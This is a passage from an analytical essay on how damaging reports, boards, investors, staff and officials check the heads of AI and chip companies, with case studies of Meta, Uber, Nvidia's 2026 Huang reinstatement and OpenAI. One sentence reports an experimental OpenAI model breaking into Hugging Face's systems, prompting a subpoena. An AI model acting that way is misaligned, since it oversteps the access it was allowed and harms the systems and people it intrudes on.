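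A chief executive with a majority of the shareholder votes most resembles a second-term mayor, because neither has to worry about losing an election. Second-term mayors seem to have responded to audits about as much as first-term ones, which is somewhat encouraging. But those mayors were stealing public money, which was plainly a crime, and they had no control over the federal police. Brazil has about 5,500 municipalities, so it could jail any one mayor without much harm to the country. A government that depends on a company's frontier models might be far more reluctant to prosecute that company's chief executive.

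We also can't use results from small towns and post-Soviet companies to estimate how likely an AI executive is to lose their position after a damaging story. There are only a handful of such executives, and journalists don't expose them at random. The Russian result may transfer better than the Brazilian one to a company that still needs outside capital, since its managers have a reason to care what foreign investors read. Managers of a company that could pay for its own computing power would have less reason to care.

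Another difference is that Brazil's auditors visited towns chosen by lottery and had the right to open the accounts, so they did not need a leak or anyone in the town hall who was willing to talk. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil with Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits and the fall in corruption did not last. An AI regulator with a similar power could inspect a company's access logs without warning, and a chief executive who had turned logging off would then have to explain the missing logs.

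## Meta and Nvidia: what investors did after damaging reports

The Russian managers who reversed abuses needed money from foreign investors, who read the *Financial Times*. Shareholders in big American technology companies also read about scandals, but they often lack the votes to act, and sometimes they don't want to. At Meta, most outside shareholders who voted in 2019 wanted to reduce Mark Zuckerberg's power, but he outvoted them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train many frontier models, lacked such voting power and resigned two weeks after a damaging report. The directors reinstated him eleven days later, and the shares rose by nearly a third.

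### How Zuckerberg outvotes the other owners

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares trade publicly and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg holds most of them.

If a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares, and only the founder's carry ten votes, the founder's share of the votes is

10f / (1 + 9f)

The founder holds a majority of the votes once f exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. A founder can therefore sell nine-tenths of the company and still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

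Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta. Suppose the company had 1,000 shares and he held 130 of them, all Class B. He would have 1,300 votes and everyone else together would have 870. If he opposed a proposal, the result would depend on the outside shareholders as follows.

| Outside shareholders in favour | Votes for | Votes against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 435 | 1,735 | 20% |
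| 68% | 592 | 1,578 | 27% |
| 100% | 870 | 1,300 | 40% |

Zuckerberg's majority of the votes also lets him choose Meta's directors. They have the legal power to dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace them at the next election. American stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors but exempt companies in which one person holds most of the votes.

### Cambridge Analytica and Frances Haugen

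In March 2018, newspapers in London and New York reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook's shares fell about 7 percent on the next trading day and 18 percent within two weeks, but had recovered by mid-May.

The shares fell much more sharply in July, when the company warned of slower growth and higher costs. They lost 19 percent, or about $120 billion in market value, in a day. The scandal probably contributed, since some of the new spending was on privacy and security, but investors reacted far more strongly to the forecast than they had to the original stories.

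Several public pension officials then supported a proposal to give Facebook an independent chair. Zuckerberg was both chairman and chief executive, so he led the board that was supposed to supervise him. The company replied that separating the posts would cause confusion and inefficiency. The proposal went to a vote at the annual meeting in May 2019. By shareholder activists' count, 68 percent of the outside votes supported it, and 83 percent supported another proposal to give every share one vote. The independent chair proposal received only about 20 percent of all votes. That is lower than the 27 percent in the table because other insiders also held ten-vote shares and some outsiders did not vote.

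These shareholders were not asking Zuckerberg to leave. Many probably wanted him to keep running the company with somebody else overseeing him. The vote was also easy to cast because everyone knew the proposal would fail.

The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, had more success. In July 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to create an independent privacy committee on its board, with members who would be hard to fire. Zuckerberg also had to certify personally that the company was complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient towards him. But the settlement took away some of his control over privacy, which no shareholder vote could have done.

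Courts could also limit Zuckerberg. Facebook planned to issue new non-voting shares, which would have let him give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, days before he was due to testify. Shareholders also sued him and other directors over the privacy failures that the Cambridge Analytica stories had exposed. The defendants settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025, more than seven years after the stories appeared.

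Frances Haugen's disclosures had even less effect on Zuckerberg's position. Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories from them in September 2021. The research included findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook's shares fell about 5 percent the day after she identified herself on television, but its services also failed for about six hours that day, so nobody can say how much of the fall she caused. Another proposal for an independent chair failed in May 2022.

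By then the shares were falling for other reasons. They lost 26 percent in one day in February 2022, after the company reported a drop in daily users and a weak forecast, and by November they had fallen about three-quarters from their peak. In October the investor Brad Gerstner, whose fund owned a tiny part of the company, published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff and spending. About two weeks later, Zuckerberg announced 11,000 layoffs. Gerstner could not have outvoted him, and may only have told him what he already knew. Zuckerberg still owned about an eighth of Meta, so the falling price was costing him a lot of money too.

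### Why Uber's investors could force out Travis Kalanick

Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, also held shares with extra votes. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of managers who had ignored her complaints. Over the next few weeks reporters revealed that Uber had used software to avoid officials who were trying to catch its drivers. They also published a video of Kalanick arguing with an Uber driver. The board commissioned an inquiry, and in June Kalanick took leave.

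On 20 June five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, demanded that Kalanick resign at once, and he did so within hours. The *New York Times* reported that the five held about 40 percent of the votes. By most accounts, Kalanick and two long-standing allies together held a majority, so he might well have won a formal vote.

Uber's chief executive had less power than those votes suggest because the company was losing billions of dollars a year and would need more capital. New investors were unlikely to provide it while existing ones were publicly trying to remove him. His allies' fortunes were also in Uber shares, so they had to consider how a long fight would affect the value of those shares. Facebook, by contrast, made a $22 billion profit in the year of the Cambridge Analytica stories and did not need to raise capital.

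Uber was also still private, so its investors could not easily sell, whereas an unhappy Facebook shareholder could sell in seconds. Benchmark's Uber stake was worth billions of dollars, and the firm had little choice but to fight for it.

Kalanick kept his shares and his board seat, and he tried to regain influence. Benchmark sued him in August. In September, after the other directors had hired a permanent successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, Kalanick appointed two new directors without consulting the rest of the board. In January 2018, a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank came with an agreement to end the extra votes. Kalanick's resignation lasted because the investors kept fighting for months after he signed it.

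### Nvidia, 29 October to 17 November 2026

Nvidia has one class of shares, and Huang, who had run the company for 33 years, owned less than 4 percent of them. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* dates the scandal from 29 October, when the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had linked Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. Some officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. China dismissed the allegations.

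On 8 November Huang admitted to employees in an email, NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and promised to cooperate with a board investigation. The directors said that day that they had confidence in him and "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised, according to NVIDIA. The independent directors then hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney, to lead the inquiry, NVIDIA announced.

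A second story ended that support. On 11 November the *New York Times* reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him (Martin 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). Some Nvidia resellers had already heard from uneasy customers, and at least one customer was delaying a purchase. The board accepted Huang's resignation the day the story ran.

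NVIDIA announced it the next morning. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. The directors started looking for a permanent successor.

Huang's supporters began campaigning to bring him back. Elon Musk said he had signed a petition, and one ally told the *Financial Times* that they were asking technology leaders to press the board and seek help from the White House. President Trump had first suggested Tim Cook of Apple as a replacement, but by 16 November he was telling reporters that he "would not mind" if Huang returned.

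On the morning of 17 November, Huang publicly offered to come back. That evening Jones told analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*. Jones said Huang had resigned after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The board may have been less united than Jones suggested. *‘We’ve got this’* (Dina, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that three directors still supported Huang.

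Nvidia also announced record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that day, about double that of a year earlier. The quarter had ended on 25 October, while Huang was still in charge, so investors could not tell from the results how the company would do without him.

### The return

On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on social media that reinstating Huang would be best for the company and the country. *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also joined that day's board meeting by telephone. One source told Axios that Trump pushed for Huang's return harder than Huang did. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and board member. They announced his return on Monday, six days after Jones had ruled it out.

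According to NVIDIA, the directors' reasons were that several discussions with Huang had satisfied them of his candour and ability to lead, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump told CNBC that the board had asked for this assurance and that his administration had given it (Tangermann, 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*).

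The directors did not mention the code of conduct, which Jones had given as the reason for the resignation. Nobody had withdrawn or disproved the report about the relationship with a subordinate. The directors may have decided that resigning was punishment enough, but they did not say so in their announcement.

### What the share price can and cannot show

Mawson (2026), in *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*, gives the prices on the day Nvidia announced the resignation, when the shares fell as much as 14.3 percent before recovering most of the loss. Singh, in *Jensen Huang is Back*, gives a midday price from the day Huang returned. The two approximate figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

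| Date in November 2026 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, close | Last price before the announcement | About $174 |
| 12th, close | Nvidia announces the resignation | $166.19 |
| 20th, close | Last price before the return | About $126 |
| 23rd, midday | Nvidia announces the return | $166.60 |

The shares finished the 23rd up nearly 31 percent, a gain of almost $1 trillion. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, calculates that about a quarter of the company's market value that day had come from the return. This does not necessarily mean that investors thought Huang was worth a quarter of Nvidia.

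However, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.3 percent when he resigned. If he was worth a quarter of the company, investors were very slow to react. Perhaps they expected the board to bring him back until Jones's refusal on the 17th. Part of the later fall may also have had little to do with Huang, since other technology shares were falling too. His return halted a slide that had put the S&P 500 into a correction, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026). Some buyers were presumably reacting to news that the president would step in to support the industry.

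The market therefore gives only a rough idea of Huang's value to Nvidia, but the directors did not need an accurate figure. They had watched the company lose about a quarter of its value in six trading days and could reasonably expect shareholders to blame them.

### Did the board do its job?

Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) attributes the board's reversal to pressure from Trump, investors and employees. Several governance experts thought the directors should have resisted that pressure. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University called it "crazy" to bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and said shareholders should demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College said Huang had learned that he could do anything he wanted and get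 away with it.

Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School thinks directors stop being independent after about eight years. At least three of Nvidia's ten directors, including Jones, had joined in 1993. But Jones was the director who publicly refused to have Huang back, and newer directors were among those who voted for his return, so tenure does not explain much here.

Criticism of Trump's involvement is harder to answer. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says in The Business Times article *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026) that his involvement fitted his administration's habit of interfering in management decisions. Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia University calls the pattern "Presidentialism". Chief executives who are close to the president can use that friendship to protect themselves from their own boards.

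The directors' one good argument was that their duty was to the shareholders. Major shareholders wanted Huang back, according to the Wall Street analyst Dan Ives, and a board that kept him out while the company lost hundreds of billions of dollars might have been protecting its own reputation at the shareholders' expense. The directors also had to rely on the government on national security, since a company cannot check secret intelligence itself.

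But the assurance came from an administration whose president was openly campaigning for the result, and the board's own investigation had not finished. Trump may also have made up to $15 million on Nvidia shares after the return, according to Business Standard. The directors could have appointed Kress for six months while they waited for Kim's findings, but by the 23rd they had evidently decided that was too long.

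### What nobody has proved

Misuse of power was not proven in this case. Huang admitted personal misconduct, and Nvidia's chair said it broke company standards. Basu writes that Huang had lied about his relationship with the suspected spy, while the board said it was satisfied with his candour. Hanson points out that no publicly disclosed evidence shows he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump, citing his attorney general, said there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

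The investigations continued after Huang's return. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), the Republican chairmen of three House committees said that the board's "brief internal investigation" did not settle the national security questions. They had arranged to interview Huang on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel the next day. California's attorney general, who does not answer to the president, is asking whether advanced chips or confidential information went to China and whether Nvidia misled investors.

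Before his return, Huang had also agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman had asked him to testify on 3 December, according to Hanson. Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat due to take over the committee, called the reinstatement "reckless" and said Huang, Nvidia's executives and its directors still owed Congress answers. Another Democratic senator, Kirsten Gillibrand, wanted both Huang and the directors to testify in public, AsiaOne reported.

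Huang returned to slightly more oversight. Jones stayed on as chair, a new committee of independent directors oversees national security and export controls, and Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to another board committee. If the reports had never appeared, Huang would probably be running Nvidia without these checks. The directors have already changed their minds once, and how much the checks restrain Huang will depend on them.

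The first four steps from story to removal all happened at Nvidia within two weeks. Sources talked, a newspaper published the story, Huang confirmed part of it, and the board accepted his resignation. The fifth step failed because the directors did not stick to their decision.

### Who can dismiss the heads of the leading companies

The boards of all six companies below have the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. As of late 2026, the people in the last column can replace directors they disagree with.

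| Company | Head | Who can dismiss the head | Who can replace those directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | OpenAI's board | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Anthropic's board | A trust without a financial stake in the company can choose a majority; shareholders choose the others |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | The board of its parent, Alphabet | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half the votes |
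| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's board | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | The board of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | Musk, with most of the votes |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Nvidia's board | Shareholders, with one vote per share |

Musk and Zuckerberg are the only two who can vote out directors who try to dismiss them. Before the merger, SpaceX told American communications regulators that Musk had about 42 percent of its equity and 79 percent of its votes, so he could sell a large part of his holding and still keep control. At Tesla, where he had no majority, a regulator forced him in 2018 to give up the chairmanship for three years, though he remained chief executive. The regulator alleged in its complaint that he had misled investors on Twitter.

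Pichai is in a weaker position than either of them, because he runs Google only as long as Page and Brin want him to. A story that turned them against him would probably be enough to remove him, though it could do little to Page and Brin.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give the final say to people who do not profit from the company's shares. These people can dismiss a leader whom investors want to keep without losing money on shares. But they also need the company to survive the decision, and investors and staff can threaten to make it fail.

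### When investors want a leader gone, and when they want the leader back

A shareholder who cares only about money will compare what the scandal will cost if the leader stays, in fines, lost customers and departing staff, with what the company will lose if the leader goes. Meta's $5 billion fine was small for the company, though very large for a regulator to impose. If shareholders believe a chief executive is worth even a tenth of Nvidia's one-day gain, or about $100 billion, few scandals will cost them that much.

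Uber's investors had reached the opposite conclusion about Kalanick. Scandals had become part of how the company worked, so the investors expected more as long as he stayed.

Neither calculation includes harm to anyone outside the company. The chief executive in the earlier example used a secret model to help an ally's election campaign and find embarrassing facts about legislators. If that leads to weaker regulation, her shareholders may gain. They would have a financial reason to want her removed only if they expected prosecutors to act or feared that she would deceive them too.

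Investors who own shares across the whole market have another reason to be cautious. Huang's return lifted the Nasdaq 100 as well as Nvidia, and many large funds hold most of the companies in that index. When the rest of the AI industry depends on a company, its head is therefore protected by the savings of people who may never have chosen to invest in it.

Investors are most likely to want a leader back while the post is still open. Uber had a permanent successor about ten weeks after Kalanick resigned, and Kalanick never ran the company again. Nvidia began its search only on the day it announced Huang's departure, so to everyone who disliked the falling share price, bringing him back was an obvious way to stop it. A board that already had a credible successor would still have had to face the president, but it could have told shareholders who would run the company.

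## OpenAI: what revelations changed and what they did not

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023 and agreed to his return the following Tuesday night. Reporters have since published damaging material about OpenAI's leaders several times, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, still run it. The company did drop a harsh employment practice within a week of one story, and it publicly distanced itself from Brockman's political donations.

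### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full legal authority to do it. The non-profit controlled the business, no shareholder could outvote its directors, and Altman had no special shares.

No newspaper story had prompted the decision. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be in charge. He was so afraid of Altman that he sent them to the other directors as disappearing messages, according to a later *New Yorker* article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. The directors published none of this material. They distrusted Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go, according to *The Fall and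 Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, backed Altman and announced a new research team for him to lead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft, and some had already left by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the revolt. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

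That weekend, Fortune (2023) quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's description of OpenAI's structure as "basically a time bomb". OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its money and computing power, which gave Microsoft a kind of control that was not written in any document. In selectorate theory's terms, Altman's winning coalition was his staff and Microsoft, though the directors thought they were the coalition. By 21 November the board had given in, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

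The staff might not have behaved differently even if they had seen Sutskever's evidence. Two of the people who knew most about it, Sutskever himself and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed the letter asking for Altman's return. Murati had criticised Altman's management in a memo to him the year before. They presumably thought that losing most of the company's staff would be worse than keeping Altman.

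### A review without a published report

As part of the settlement, the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the firm's lawyers examined 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

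The second phrase means only that the directors had no obligation to dismiss him. It leaves open whether they had good reason to. The summary did not explain what had destroyed their trust.

The *New Yorker* later reported that the lawyers had briefed directors orally and produced no written report. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage thezvi quotes. Some directors told the magazine that continuing doubts about the review could require another.

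### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose the company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused, although he said his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

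Altman replied on social media the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. On 22 May Piper published company documents that cast doubt on this claim of ignorance, because he had signed some of those that gave OpenAI this power over equity. The following day, six days after the episode began, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

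The terms threatened everyone who worked at OpenAI, because they would all leave one day. The story also came out just after the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Losing well-known researchers made it harder for OpenAI to defend a threat to take its employees' savings.

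OpenAI also lost little by giving way, since by its own account it had never used the power it gave up. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but the board never publicly examined the discrepancy between his signature and his statement.

Even so, the change let former employees criticise OpenAI without risking their equity, which probably helped reporters who later sought them as sources.

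### Who can dismiss Altman since the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation has special rights to appoint and remove all the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

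The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They let it go ahead on conditions that include the following:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
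- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

Formally, this is a stronger check than most technology companies have. Altman received no shares in the restructuring, so he cannot outvote the shareholders. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, although an independent trust can appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

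The weakness at OpenAI is that the foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. In April 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *New Yorker*, and Altman was on both. If the company's directors ignored serious misconduct by him, the foundation could replace them, but its directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board. The requirement for a second foundation director who is not on the company's board helps only a little, since two people cannot outvote the others.

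The attorneys general are more independent because they do not owe their posts to Altman, and they can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. But those commitments cover the company's mission, its safety procedures and the make-up of its boards, and none allows a state to dismiss a chief executive for misleading his colleagues.

### The *New Yorker* investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent more than a year on "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which the *New Yorker* published on 6 April 2026. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they say they spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself many times. They also obtained Sutskever's memos and notes Dario Amodei kept before he left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

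Many of their allegations concern what Altman told people inside the company:

- Amodei's notes describe a 2019 deal with Microsoft in which he found a clause that undermined his main safety demand. Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this.
- Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention it during many hours of briefings with the board.
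- OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to Sutskever and Leike's safety team. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1 and 2 percent. The team's researchers believed that the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.
- In the company's early years, executives discussed a plan to raise money by making governments, including those of China and Russia, compete for its technology. OpenAI says this was one of many ideas it considered, and Brockman says he was not serious about it.

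Marantz says he and Farrow found no "smoking gun". The case against Altman consists of many smaller incidents, most of which would not lead to a chief executive's dismissal on their own. The reporters also spent months investigating rumours that his rivals had been spreading about his private life. They found no evidence for them, and Farrow thinks such claims distract from better-supported criticism.

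Readers outside the company could not easily check the rest. Some witnesses spoke on the record, but NonZero Newsletter described the article as full of anonymous testimony. Readers had to trust the reporters' judgement of dozens of private conversations, whereas anyone could watch the video of a bribe in Peru without relying on a witness.

On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. In a blog post that day he called the New Yorker article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also admitted that he was averse to conflict and had handled himself badly with the old board. He apologised to people he had hurt but did not offer to resign.

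### What officials and investors did next

The board announced no new investigation, and no revolt by staff or investors followed. Legislators and state officials did act within about five weeks, but mainly on the narrower subject of Altman's personal investments. On 16 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it at a price that would have increased Helion's value more than sixfold.

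The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May, asking for a briefing and OpenAI's records on conflicts of interest since 2015. The letter cited the *Journal* and Reuters but did not mention the *New Yorker*. Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company went public. They pointed out that state pension funds would probably have to buy the shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). One of the ten, the West Virginia Attorney General, accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing".

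Officials probably chose this subject because they had rules to apply to it. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose executives' conflicts of interest, and leaving them out can be illegal, whereas telling two colleagues contradictory stories usually isn't.

A trial that opened in late April put much more of the evidence on record. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing to undo its conversion into a for-profit business and remove Altman. In a video deposition, lawyers asked Murati whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023. After a long pause, she answered, "Not always." Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

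The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and on 18 May the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial had made witnesses answer under oath, as the Watergate hearings did, but the claim that could have led to Altman's removal was dismissed without a ruling on whether he had deceived anyone.

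Investors did not visibly lose confidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after the verdict OpenAI was still worth $852 billion and preparing to go public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September Altman postponed the share sale beyond 2026, saying the company needed to put safety first. Doubts about him may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that they did.

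State prosecutors also used their power to demand documents, but over other matters. Condon reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several states subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena about an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Neither investigation began with the question of whether Altman tells the truth, though both could hurt OpenAI and might eventually reach its leaders.

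### Brockman's political donations

Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political network that has spent heavily against some supporters of stricter AI laws. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that they had paid half of it by the end of June 2026. The network says it favours federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

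Many OpenAI employees disliked the network's tactics and did not want people to think it spoke for them. In May they confronted Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting and asked him to clarify the company's relationship with the network, one employee told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

In a statement published on 1 June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed the network nor could see into its operations. OpenAI also criticised astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

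Transformer found that the statement left things out. Lehane had advised on setting up the network, and the head of an affiliated group, Build American AI, had texted in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved.

OpenAI also changed its position on legislation. After staff objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, it dropped that bill and endorsed a much stricter one. Build American AI later endorsed the stricter bill, and Leading the Future supported a New York safety law after spending about $8.2 million against the legislator who had co-written it.

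On 2 October, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published in Semafor, revealed more about the staff's role by reporting on internal Slack messages. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview of the statement on the day it appeared. The article came four months after the statement, so it cannot have caused it. Earlier stories had made the donations embarrassing for OpenAI employees, and they complained to managers who had to listen.

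Brockman kept his post and gained power. Several senior executives, including Altman's top deputy, left over the summer, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described Brockman as becoming more involved at every level. By late August Brockman was running daily operations, although Altman was still chief executive, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### When staff pressure works

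| Episode | Who applied pressure | What changed | What happened to the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, 2023 | Staff, investors and Microsoft, for Altman | Most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats | Altman returned within five days |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Current and former staff | OpenAI dropped the terms in six days | Both stayed |
| *New Yorker* and *Journal* stories, 2026 | Legislators, state officials | Closer scrutiny of Altman's investments | Both stayed |
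| Brockman's donations, 2026 | Staff | A public statement and support for a stricter bill | Brockman's role grew |

The table suggests that publicity changes OpenAI's policies when staff take up the complaint, but leaves its leaders in place. Four episodes at one company cannot establish a rule, but earlier events at OpenAI give some idea of how this pattern might work.

The plan to make governments compete for OpenAI's technology did not reach the press at the time. Executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting, so the threat to leave can work without press coverage. Page Hedley, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of causing a war between great powers.

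Staff pressure failed to secure the computing power, potentially worth more than a billion dollars, that OpenAI had promised the safety team. Leike complained internally, and Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. He complained publicly when he resigned, but OpenAI still dissolved the team. By contrast, OpenAI lost almost nothing by giving up the exit terms. Staff seem to win when the company has little to lose by conceding, even on subjects that matter a great deal to them.

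Press coverage lets employees know that their colleagues have seen the same facts, as it could for doubtful directors. Once everyone has read the same article about the president's donations, an employee can raise them at a meeting with less risk. Reporters also give employees facts they could not get from inside the company, such as the text messages about who funded Build American AI.

But employees own equity too, and removing Altman could make it worth less, so they can oppose one of his policies and still want him to stay. When OpenAI discussed investing in Helion, some employees avoided the Slack channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court, according to the *Journal* article that the House Oversight Committee quoted. They were uneasy about Altman's conflict of interest but kept quiet to protect themselves.

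Fearn reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a political group opposing Leading the Future. Almost all of it came from one research engineer, and the total was less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future. An activist quoted by Fearn saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI's employees felt free to oppose their leaders.

That freedom looked less secure by October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, at least two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The company said they had committed a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), while the researchers accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source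 of a leak to the press and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They addressed the letter partly to the foundation's safety committee, which can stop a model's release but has no obvious power to reinstate dismissed staff.

OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company has to protect some secrets. But other employees cannot tell exactly where the limit is, and they know OpenAI has used ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. If they become more cautious, the next damaging story will be harder to report, and fewer people inside will be willing to act on it.

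### The case that Altman stayed on the merits

Many people who knew Altman well may have considered the allegations and decided that they did not justify dismissal, so his survival does not prove that he is entrenched.

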